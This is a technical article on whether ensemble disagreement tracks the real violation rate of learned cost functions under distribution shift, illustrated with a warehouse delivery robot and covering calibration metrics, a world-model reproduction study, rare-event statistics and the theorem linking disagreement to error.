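# Calibration of learned cost and constraint functions under distribution shift

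## Learned cost functions and what calibration asks of them

A learned cost function is a model trained on past examples to predict whether, or how badly, a situation or action breaks a constraint. The constraint may be physical, such as a robot keeping clear of people and shelves, or social, such as a chatbot not giving harmful answers. Developers train these models when nobody can write the constraint down completely, then train or steer an AI system to avoid the violations the model predicts. The system's safety in practice depends on how well those predictions match the violation rate, which is the share of actions or episodes that actually break the constraint.

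Predicted violation rates can stop matching actual ones under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in the training data. Labels for the new conditions are usually scarce at first, so developers look for a warning sign that doesn't require labels. They often train an ensemble, which is a set of models for the same task, and treat disagreement among the models on an input as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. It is unclear whether this disagreement tracks the actual violation rate once conditions have changed.

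One example is a delivery robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. Its developers trained its collision model on months of driving over dry floors.

### The constrained decision problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r$ and incurs a cost $c$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and the aim is to find the policy that solves

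$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the limit on expected cost. For the robot, the reward might be the number of parcels delivered, and the cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The limit $d$ then caps the expected discounted number of collisions per run. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish hard constraints from soft ones in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In a hard constraint, $d$ is the lowest cost any run can have, usually zero. In a soft constraint, single runs may exceed $d$ as long as the average does not.

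All of this assumes that someone can supply the cost $c$. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives self-driving as an example where this is difficult. The reward is easy to specify as time to the destination, but a cost that covers aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking must account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and it depends partly on subjective judgement. The paper's method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), learns the cost from labels instead. An evaluator labels each segment of a recorded run by whether anything unsafe happened in it, and every state-action pair inherits its segment's label. A classifier trained on these pairs then estimates the probability that a given pair is safe.

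Some of the inherited labels are wrong, because a harmless stretch of aisle just before a crash is also labelled "unsafe". The classifier's best possible estimate for a given pair is $d_g/(d_g+d_b)$, where $d_g$ and $d_b$ are the frequencies with which the pair occurs in safe and in unsafe segments. RLSF counts the pair as a violation when that estimate falls below one half, so a safe pair that turns up in unsafe segments six times out of ten counts as a violation. These errors are on the cautious side, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the inferred cost is also within it on the true cost. But the proof assumes some feedback on every state, and that assumption fails under distribution shift. In simulation, RLSF came to within about 80% of the best run of a method that knew the true cost in 7 of 11 tasks. A script supplied the labels in those simulations, and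 human labels would be noisier.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use only a single safe-or-unsafe label for each trajectory, with both the cost and the limit unknown. Their method, TraCeS, predicts the probability that a trajectory is safe by multiplying scores between 0 and 1, one per time step, so a low score marks the step where safety was lost. The policy must keep the expected predicted probability of safety at 0.9 or above. This amounts to requiring that at least 90% of runs be safe only if the predicted probabilities match the share of runs that turn out safe. Low and Kumar also tried a simpler model with an explicit cost and an explicit limit. Adding the same constant to both leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the labels alone cannot determine the level of either. On a simulated hopping robot task with a true limit of 25, policies trained on the simpler model averaged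 a true cost of 284, compared with 17 for the version with a score per step.

The other main source is expert demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that experts often cannot state their constraints, even though they follow them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, surveyed by Liu and colleagues, infers the constraints from the experts' behaviour in alternating steps. An agent plans the most rewarding route, and the method infers a forbidden region where that route enters states the expert never visited. These steps repeat until the agent's routes match the expert's. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, need no unsafe data. They fit a dynamics model to the demonstrations, use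 it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and treat that behaviour as infeasible, reasoning that a constraint probably kept the expert from taking an easy gain.

Several methods that learn constraints from demonstrations in effect estimate the probability that a step belongs with the demonstrated ones, which differs from the probability that it violates a constraint. A step the expert never took may be forbidden or merely unvisited, and a dataset with no violations provides no observed violation rate for checking calibration.

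### Four learned models

Experiments on disagreement rarely test the cost function by itself. Four kinds of model come up, and they answer different questions.

A learned cost function predicts whether the present case is a violation. A cost critic predicts the total future cost of an action under a given policy, so the correct prediction changes whenever the policy does, even if the constraint stays the same. A world model predicts what happens next, such as where a robot will be half a second after it brakes. A reward model scores outputs by how much people prefer them, and developers use it mostly to train language models.

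Evidence about one of these is only indirect evidence about another. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the expected cost as a function of the policy and the true, unknown dynamics, so a perfect cost function applied to a poor world model's predictions still yields wrong forecasts. Errors in the world model also don't translate evenly into missed violations. Misjudging the robot's position by ten centimetres is harmless in an open aisle but can cause a collision beside a rack. An ensemble of world models could therefore disagree widely where errors are harmless and only slightly where a small error would lead to a violation.

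Reward models are even further from being cost functions in the full sense, because they learn from comparisons. Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference, so a reward model has no natural zero and no point at which an output becomes a violation. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds of model for one chatbot: a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness, and a cost model on comparisons of harmfulness plus a label marking each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The labels set the boundary at zero, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below, which makes the cost model a learned cost function in that full sense.

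### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. In the stock example, which Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, also uses, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. To check the robot's collision model, its developers would gather all the actions with roughly the same predicted chance of a collision and count how many ended in one. With invented figures:

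| Predicted chance of collision | Observed share, ordinary weeks | Observed share, busy season |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% |

The model is calibrated in ordinary weeks, but every prediction is too low in the busy season. Actions with higher predictions still end in collisions more often.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 2% of all actions in ordinary weeks end in a collision, a model that gives every action a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which action to block. Calibration also depends on the population of cases, which is why the same model is calibrated in one column of the table and miscalibrated in the next.

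### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

The usual method for building an ensemble of neural networks comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks of the same design, five by default, on the full dataset and averaged their predictions. Each network started from different random weights and was trained on the examples in a different order. The intuition is that the networks will agree where training data are plentiful and extrapolate differently elsewhere. For the chance of collision in a familiar aisle, the robot's five networks might predict 2%, 3%, 2%, 2% and 3%. At a loading ramp that never appeared in training, they might predict 1%, 40%, 5%, 70% and 10%.

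Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. The networks disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1. Members of an ensemble can therefore agree on an input from outside the classes they learned if it looks like something in the training set. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations. An ensemble does not explicitly compare an input with its training inputs, so it flags an unfamiliar case only if its members happen to respond differently to it.

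Disagreement between ensemble members is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome. For example, a worker behind a shelf may or may not step out, and no model could predict which from the sensor readings. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating the two jointly, describes how each looks in an ensemble. If all the members put the chance of a collision near 50%, the uncertainty is aleatoric; if half put it near 100% and half near 0%, it is epistemic. The average is about 50% in both cases, so only the spread of the predictions distinguishes them.

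Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a counterexample to prove that this definition conflicts with the standard mathematical measure. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label equals a hidden bit, which the first region's labels do not depend on. No amount of further data from the first region reduces the one bit of uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, the robot's developers will not learn how it brakes on water from another year of dry-floor logs, but they might from an afternoon of tests on a wet floor.

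### Four kinds of shift

Suppose rain blows in through the loading doors. The kind of shift this causes depends on the robot's sensors. If one of them measures moisture and the collision model takes its reading as an input, the result is covariate shift: readings that were rare in training become common, but the probability of a collision given any full set of readings stays the same.

If the robot has no such sensor, the readings look just as they did on dry floors, but the robot now needs longer to stop. A combination of speed, load and distance that used to carry a 1% chance of collision now carries a higher one. This is conditional shift, and it is hard to detect from disagreement because the members' predictions depend only on the inputs, which have not changed. Liu and colleagues describe a natural example from driving, where the safe gap between merging cars depends on the weather.

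Label-prior shift changes how often violations occur but not the distribution of inputs among violations or among non-violations. For example, collisions might rise from 2% to 6% of situations in the busy season, while the kinds of situation that end in a collision stay the same. Bayes' rule gives the correction, which multiplies the odds of a collision by the same factor for every input, here $(0.06/0.94)/(0.02/0.98) \approx 3.1$. Probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% then become the 3%, 26% and 76% in the table's last column.

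The developers can also cause a shift themselves. If they optimise the robot's route planner against the collision model, the planner will favour manoeuvres with a low predicted cost. Some of these are safe, but the model underestimates the cost of others, such as cutting fast behind a rack where no training run went. This is policy-induced shift, a change in the inputs caused by optimising a policy against the learned model. Unlike rain, it steers the robot towards the model's mistakes. Low and Kumar retrain their constraint model during policy training because each policy update changes the trajectories the policy produces. For a similar reason, Chirra and colleagues send a trajectory to the evaluator only when it contains enough states that no earlier feedback covered.

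### Ranking and scale

Disagreement tracks violations to the extent that inputs with higher disagreement also have larger errors (ranking) and the size of the disagreement matches the size of the error (scale). Tangsali and colleagues found that calibration, the ranking of errors and the response to shift are distinct properties, and that the order of competing methods can depend on which property is measured.

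*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies cost functions learned from human comparisons of trajectories. Such a function can rank every trajectory correctly and still understate the expected cost, because true costs tend to have a heavy tail. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit the next. Suppose five runs have true costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 44, and a model predicts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ranking is perfect, but the predicted average is 2 and the true average is 10. The policy therefore appears to meet a limit of $d = 5$ when its true average cost is twice that limit.

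Which property matters depends on the use. A warehouse that sends the most doubtful 5% of manoeuvres to a human operator needs only the ranking. A safety filter replaces a proposed action with a safer one when it predicts a violation. If it adds the disagreement to the predicted risk and compares the sum with a fixed limit, it needs the scale as well. If the typical disagreement on wet floors doubles from 2 to 4 percentage points while the typical error grows from 2 points to 20, the operator may still receive the right cases, but the filter's margin is too small by a factor of five.

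## Measuring disagreement and comparing it with violations

For each input, an ensemble outputs one number per network. Developers combine these numbers into a prediction and a disagreement score, then compare both with recorded violations. Of these two steps, only the comparison requires labels. Three situations for the warehouse robot illustrate the process, each with five networks that predict the probability of a collision.

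- **A** is a familiar aisle on a dry floor. The networks predict 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, and 2% of such manoeuvres end in a collision.
- **B** is a blind corner where workers often step out. The networks predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and half of the manoeuvres end in a collision.
- **C** is an aisle like A after rain has wet the floor. The robot has no moisture sensor, so the networks predict 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, but 40% of the manoeuvres now end in a collision.

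### From member outputs to a disagreement score

Let $p_m(x)$ be the probability of a violation that member $m$ of $M$ assigns to input $x$. The ensemble's prediction is the mean,

$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(x),$$

which is 0.02 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.02 for C. The mean leaves out how far the members differ.

The variance across members measures that spread:

$$v(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(x)-\bar p(x)\big)^2 .$$

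Some authors divide by $M-1$ instead, which raises the result by a quarter for five members. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation $\sigma$, which has the same units as the predictions. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) treats the variance as the epistemic part of the total uncertainty, using the identity

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(1-p_m)+v .$$

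The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $\bar p$, and the first term on the right is the aleatoric part. For B the identity gives 0.25 = 0.15 + 0.10. For C the identity assigns nearly all the uncertainty to randomness because the members agree, even though the real problem is their lack of information about the floor. The variance of the members' predictions also does not depend on how high the predictions are. It is the same for predictions of 0.01 and 0.03 as for 0.49 and 0.51, although the risk triples in the first case and barely changes in the second.

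The pairwise disagreement rate uses decisions instead of probabilities. Each member votes "violation" if its probability reaches a threshold, here 0.5, and the rate is the share of pairs whose votes differ. If $K$ of the $M$ members vote "violation", it equals

$$D(x)=\frac{2K(M-K)}{M(M-1)} .$$

In B, three members vote "violation" and two do not, so 6 of the 10 pairs differ and $D=0.6$. Under certain conditions the average of $D$ equals the models' error rate, a theoretical justification that the variance lacks. But $D$ is coarse, since with five members it can only be 0, 0.4 or 0.6, and two members at 0.02 and 0.45 count as agreeing.

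The mutual-information score compares the uncertainty of the mean with the average uncertainty of the members:

$$I(x)=h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}h(p_m),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $h$ is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. In B the mean has an entropy of 1 bit and the members average 0.68, so the score is 0.32 bits. Researchers commonly read this score as epistemic uncertainty, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) dispute that reading in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They argue that a learner who knows nothing, usually represented by predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, should get the highest score, but such predictions score only about 0.28 bits. The maximum of 1 bit occurs when half the members predict 0 and half predict 1, so the score measures conflict between members more than ignorance.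 They also note that ensembles rarely have more than five to ten members, which is a small sample of the models the data would allow.

They also object that the score changes when the same spread moves to a different mean. A's small spread would score about 13 times lower if it were centred on 0.5. For rare violations this may be an advantage, since a difference between 1% and 3% matters more than one between 49% and 51%.

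| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean prediction | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.00004 | 0.10 | 0.00004 |
| Standard deviation | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0015 | 0.32 | 0.0015 |
| Error of the mean | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

A and C contain the same five numbers in a different order. The order only reflects which random seed produced which network, so any formula that treats the members alike, however elaborate, gives A and C the same value. The floor differs between A and C, but the outputs don't reflect that difference.

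### Testing the mean prediction

To test the mean, developers sort labelled cases into bins by predicted probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and observation, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar y_k-\bar p_k\big| ,$$

where bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ cases, $\bar y_k$ is its observed share of violations and $\bar p_k$ its average prediction. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) uses this form with ten bins of equal width. If violations are rare, nearly all cases fall into the lowest bin, from 0 to 10%, and errors inside that bin can cancel. Finer bins hold fewer cases each, so the estimate becomes noisier.

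The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score only by predicting the true probability. For an input with true rate $q$ and mean prediction $\bar p$, the expected score is $q(1-q)+(\bar p-q)^2$. The first term comes from randomness that no model can remove. B therefore scores 0.25 even though its mean is right, while C scores 0.38, of which 0.14 comes from the error in its mean.

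Both measures average over all cases, so a small group of missed violations can have little effect on them. Suppose the robot makes 9,900 manoeuvres like A and 100 like C, and has about 198 collisions in the dry aisles and 40 in the wet ones. Every prediction is 2% and the observed rate is 2.38%, so the ECE is only 0.38 percentage points. Yet the wet aisles account for a sixth of all collisions and have 20 times as many as predicted. The Brier score is 0.0232, close to the 0.0238 that a useless model would score by predicting zero for every manoeuvre. If the dry aisles were slightly safer than predicted, at 1.6%, the ECE would fall almost to zero.

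*Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for this kind of hidden error, in which the model is overconfident for some groups and underconfident for others but calibrated on average. The paper found it in image and language networks even after recalibration. A different metric is unlikely to reveal it. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, catalogues 82 metrics, and most of those for yes-or-no problems use only the predictions and the labels. Lane also describes a diagram that splits each bin into two groups by their input features, which can expose groups whose errors cancel. The diagram would not help with C, because the robot records no feature that distinguishes a wet aisle from a dry one.

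The gap between pooled and separate scores can be large in medical data. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. The main model had an average ECE of 2.1% overall, but 49% among patients who had the condition. The 49% overstates the miscalibration because it selects patients by the true answer. A perfectly calibrated model that gave everyone a 2% risk would be 98 points off for the patients who had the condition. The 49% is better read as a measure of how little warning the model gave for real cases.

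The same study tested whether passing patients with the most uncertain predictions to a doctor improved the results on the rest. Averaged over different cut-offs, the model's ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones fell slightly, from 0.739 to 0.705 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because strict cut-offs leave few ill patients. But referral also helped least for the conditions with the largest errors among ill patients.

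Pooled coverage similarly hides poor coverage of rare cases. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) studied prediction sets for chemical compounds that were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Coverage of the smaller class was 89.4% on a dataset with nearly equal classes, 25 points below the target on a dataset with a rarer class, and 51 points below on a third, more unbalanced dataset.

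Tests of this kind on learned cost functions under shift are less common. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the ECE of classifiers that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs for harmful content. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The ECE was generally higher when the classifiers judged the prompts than when they judged the responses. The paper suggests the attacks change the prompts more than they change the responses.

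### Testing ranking and scale

To test ranking, researchers usually compute Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the inputs once by disagreement and once by error, and without ties the coefficient is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an input's two ranks. It is +1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Across A, B and C the correlation between disagreement and the error of the mean is −0.5. B has the highest disagreement and no error, while C has the largest error and no more disagreement than A.

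The result depends on how the researcher defines error. If they measure it against single outcomes, B also has a large error, because its manoeuvres end in a collision half the time. Disagreement would then seem a better sign of a wrong probability than it is.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested ranking on ensembles of world models for simulated robots. Each member predicts the next state as a mean $\mu_m$ with its own variance $\sigma_m^2$. The combined variance is

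$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2 ,$$

where $\mu_*$ is the mean of the means. This adds the members' average estimate of randomness to the spread of their means. Another common score, the largest distance between any two members' means, uses only the spread.

Lu and colleagues first tested the models on data that other policies had collected. The Spearman correlation between the combined standard deviation and the model's squared error was 0.82 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and 0.79 for a hopping robot. To test policy-induced shift, they then trained policies inside the world model with no penalty for uncertainty, picked the five whose success the model most overestimated, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The correlation fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah and stayed at 0.79 for the hopper. Disagreement therefore still ranked errors on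 the cases a policy had exploited, but less well for HalfCheetah. They also found that a score that predicted error well could be low on inputs far from the training data, since it tracked the model's error more closely than unfamiliarity.

A rank correlation doesn't change if every disagreement score is ten times too small, so scale needs its own tests. Coverage is the share of predictions whose error is no larger than a chosen multiple of $\sigma$. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, 68% of them are within one $\sigma$ and 95% within two. The error-to-spread ratio is the mean absolute error divided by the mean $\sigma$:

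$$\text{error-to-spread ratio}=\frac{\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|}{\sum_i\sigma_i} .$$

Under the same assumption it is about 0.80, so a ratio of 1 already means that the spread is too small.

Both tests suit predictions of quantities, such as a robot's position. A collision either happens or doesn't, whereas the spread measures uncertainty about its probability, so developers of a learned cost function must first estimate the true collision rate for a group of similar inputs. For C, the error of the mean is 0.38 and the spread is 0.006, a ratio of about 60.

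Weather forecasters have long used a version of this comparison with squared errors. In *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) it takes the form

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{squared error of the mean}]=\frac{M+1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{variance across members}],$$

with the variance computed by dividing by $M-1$. The equation holds if the truth behaves statistically like one more member of the ensemble. For five members, the squared error should be 1.2 times the variance.

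Dirkson and Buehner prove that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for reliable forecasts. The averages can match even when the forecasts are unreliable, because two errors can offset each other: the members' forecasts may vary too much from one occasion to the next, while also agreeing with each other more than they agree with the truth. A constant bias, by contrast, raises the error and makes the spread look too small. Forecasters who respond by widening the spread may improve the test result but worsen the forecasts.

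There is little reason to expect training alone to give disagreement the right scale. *JUCAL* notes that disagreement depends on choices such as the batch size, the learning rate and whether each ensemble member trains on the full dataset or a random sample. Developers usually make these choices for accuracy, without checking how much disagreement results.

### The Robotic World Model reproduction

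Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both ranking and scale on Li, Krause and Hutter's Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. A follow-up, RWM-U, adds five prediction heads and lowers a policy's reward where they disagree. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the heads' mean predictions.

Singh tested the published model and rebuilt it from the papers, checking before any training that the losses and gradients matched the original code exactly. The public dataset holds ten 20-second recordings of the robot walking, with 50 time steps a second, which yield 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 time steps. Nobody recorded which data the published model was trained on, so some of its test data may have been in its training data. Singh tested the rebuilt models on recordings held out of training.

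Disagreement ranked the errors well. For the published model, the Spearman correlation between disagreement and total error was +0.90 over predictions up to 100 steps ahead, the length RWM-U uses for training policies. Errors grow with the length of a forecast, so a step counter would also correlate with error to some extent, but disagreement ranked errors better than the counter at every length from 8 steps on. In a test on 70 shorter stretches, it also ranked them better than another readily available signal, the size of the movement the model predicted.

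The spread was too small even one step ahead, where the average error was 8.3 times the spread, compared with 0.80 for a calibrated model. Only 16% of errors were within one standard deviation at one step, and 4.6% at 100 steps, against a nominal 68%. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single correction factor would work for both.

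Part of the shortfall at 100 steps comes from how the published code makes long forecasts. After each step, it averages the five heads' predictions and feeds the average back to all of them. The heads therefore start every step from the same point, so their spread reflects only one step of uncertainty while the error accumulates. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

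The heads also share most of their network, and shared parts tend to make members agree. Singh therefore trained separate networks and compared them with rebuilt versions of the shared design, again letting each member continue from its own predictions:

| Ensemble | Test data | One-sigma coverage at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, shared network | Ten recordings, possibly seen in training (20 stretches) | 33% |
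| Rebuilt, shared network | Two held-out recordings (4 stretches) | 46% |
| Five separate networks | Two held-out recordings (4 stretches) | 60% |
| Rebuilt, shared network | Ten recordings, each held out once (20 stretches) | 42% |
| Three separate networks | Ten recordings, each held out once (20 stretches) | 48% |

Separate networks did better in both comparisons but still fell short of 68%. The 60% figure comes from four stretches, too few for a statistically significant comparison. The five separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so independence may not explain the whole gain.

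Each head also estimates the randomness of its own prediction, but the penalty does not use this estimate. In the published model, the estimate was 1,827 times smaller than the error at one step. Singh traced this to the training loss, whose expected value is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$. Any positive $\sigma$ raises this value, so training pushes the estimate towards zero.

The study covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the model predicts movement, not violations. Singh trained no policy, so the effect of the wrong scale on a robot's behaviour is unknown. RWM-U was never claimed to produce calibrated intervals, and a developer can compensate for a constant error in scale by giving the penalty more weight. The recordings differ mainly in the speeds the robot was told to walk, so the scale was already poor under only a small shift.

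A similar pattern appears in fusion research. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used a five-member ensemble to predict how fast a plasma becomes unstable in two fusion devices, one of them new. Errors rose steadily with disagreement among the members, and the error intervals widened under shift. However, these intervals still contained too few of the true values for the plasmas furthest from the training data.

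### Counting rare violations

The tests above require enough violations to compare with the predictions, and a safe system produces few. If each trial has an independent chance $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is at least 5% is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Zero violations in 3,000 independent trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 0.1%.

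Smaller tests provide little evidence about rates that low. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a language model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts would get through a 520-prompt test without a failure 59% of the time. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% is even harder, since it would take 9,204 prompts without a failure to shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100.

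These figures assume that trials are independent. Manoeuvres from one run share the same floor, load and traffic, so they carry less information than the same number of independent trials. The usual approximation divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of trials per group and $r$ is their correlation. With 25 manoeuvres per run and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 manoeuvres count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

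Checking calibration takes more data than setting an upper bound. To measure a violation rate to within about 20% of its value with 95% confidence, developers need around 100 violations, which at a rate of 0.1% means 100,000 trials. They need that many for each group they want to check, such as manoeuvres with high and with low disagreement. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) estimates that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate a difference in safety for severe car crashes. It adds that a count of crashes doesn't measure risk unless the distance driven is also known.

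None of these bounds carries over to new conditions by itself. Kaur shows that a clean test does not bound the deployment rate without an assumption linking the two, because all the harm may come from cases that the test rarely included. For example, three thousand safe manoeuvres on dry floors do not bound the collision rate on wet ones. Ten labelled manoeuvres on a wet floor would probably be enough to expose C's error. At a true rate of 40%, the chance of two or more collisions in ten is 95%, compared with less than 2% at the predicted rate. But the disagreement score gives the developers no reason to test there.

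## When disagreement equals the error rate

Disagreement needs no labels, so if it equalled the error rate, developers could measure the robot's mistakes on a wet floor without waiting for collisions. The pairwise disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two members vote differently, does equal the error rate under one condition. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* while trying to explain a finding by Nakkiran and Bansal, who had trained pairs of networks on separate samples of data and found that the two networks disagreed about as often as either one was wrong. This was odd because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if their mistakes never coincide.

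### The theorem and its proof

The theorem treats ensemble members as random draws from all the networks a training procedure could produce, for example with different random seeds. Each member gives a verdict, "violation" or "safe", and no probability. For a given input, let $p$ be the share of possible members that vote "violation". The ensemble is calibrated in the theorem's sense if, among all inputs with the same $p$, a share $p$ really are violations. Then

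$$\text{expected disagreement of two members}=\text{expected error of one member}.$$

For the proof, take all the inputs with a particular $p$ and let $q$ be the true violation rate among them. Two independently drawn members disagree if the first votes "violation" and the second "safe", or the reverse, so

$$\text{disagreement}=p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

One member is wrong if it misses a violation or raises a false alarm, so

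$$\text{error}=q(1-p)+(1-q)p .$$

If $q=p$, the two expressions are equal for every value of $p$, so their averages over all inputs are also equal. The second member can stand in for the true label because, among inputs with the same $p$, its votes have the same distribution as the outcomes.

With $p=0.1$ and $q=0.1$, disagreement and error are both 0.18. If a shift raises $q$ to 0.4 while the votes stay the same, the error rises to $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.1=0.42$ and disagreement stays at 0.18. In general, error exceeds disagreement by $(q-p)(1-2p)$. Disagreement therefore underestimates error whenever most members vote "safe" and the violation rate is higher than the share of members predicting a violation.

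Both hidden changes, such as an unmeasured wet floor, and covariate shift can raise $q$. Suppose that five in six of the inputs with $p=0.1$ carry a 2% risk and the rest a 50% risk, which averages to 10%. If new conditions reverse the proportions, the average rises to 42%, although no input has become riskier. In either case, calibration under the old conditions does not guarantee calibration under the new ones.

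For problems with more than two classes, Jiang and colleagues prove the same equality under a weaker condition that pools all the classes. They also prove that disagreement and error differ by at most the ensemble's calibration error over the pooled classes. This bound can be loose, as in the example with $q=0.4$, where the calibration error is 0.6 and the difference is 0.24.

The theorem concerns the error of a single member, but most systems act on the combined prediction. With $p=q=0.1$, a majority vote always returns "safe" and is wrong 10% of the time, so the disagreement of 18% overstates its error. The condition also applies to the members' votes, not to their predicted probabilities. The predicted probability of a rare violation often falls below the voting threshold. In the familiar aisle A, for example, the predicted probabilities match the true risk of 2%, but every network votes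 "safe", which amounts to a predicted risk of zero. Disagreement is then 0, while the error is 2%.

A match between disagreement and error also doesn't prove that an ensemble is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the share of the ensemble voting for a class, $p$, is 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, while the true rates of that class are 0.25 and 0. Disagreement and error both average 0.25. If the class is "violation", the first group has two and a half times as many violations as the votes imply, and every vote for "violation" in the second group is a false alarm. The averages match because error exceeds disagreement in the first group by as much as it falls below it in the second.

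### What happened in experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on image classifiers. In one experiment they trained sets of 100 networks on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the networks differed in both training data and starting weights, their average error was 33.6% and their average disagreement was 34.8%. When the networks differed only in starting weights, their average error was 33.7% and their average disagreement was 30.7%. Training on the same examples made the networks agree somewhat more, but the increase was much smaller than one might expect.

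A single pair of networks was usually enough for a good estimate. The theorem doesn't explain this, because it concerns an average over many possible pairs and two-member ensembles were badly calibrated.

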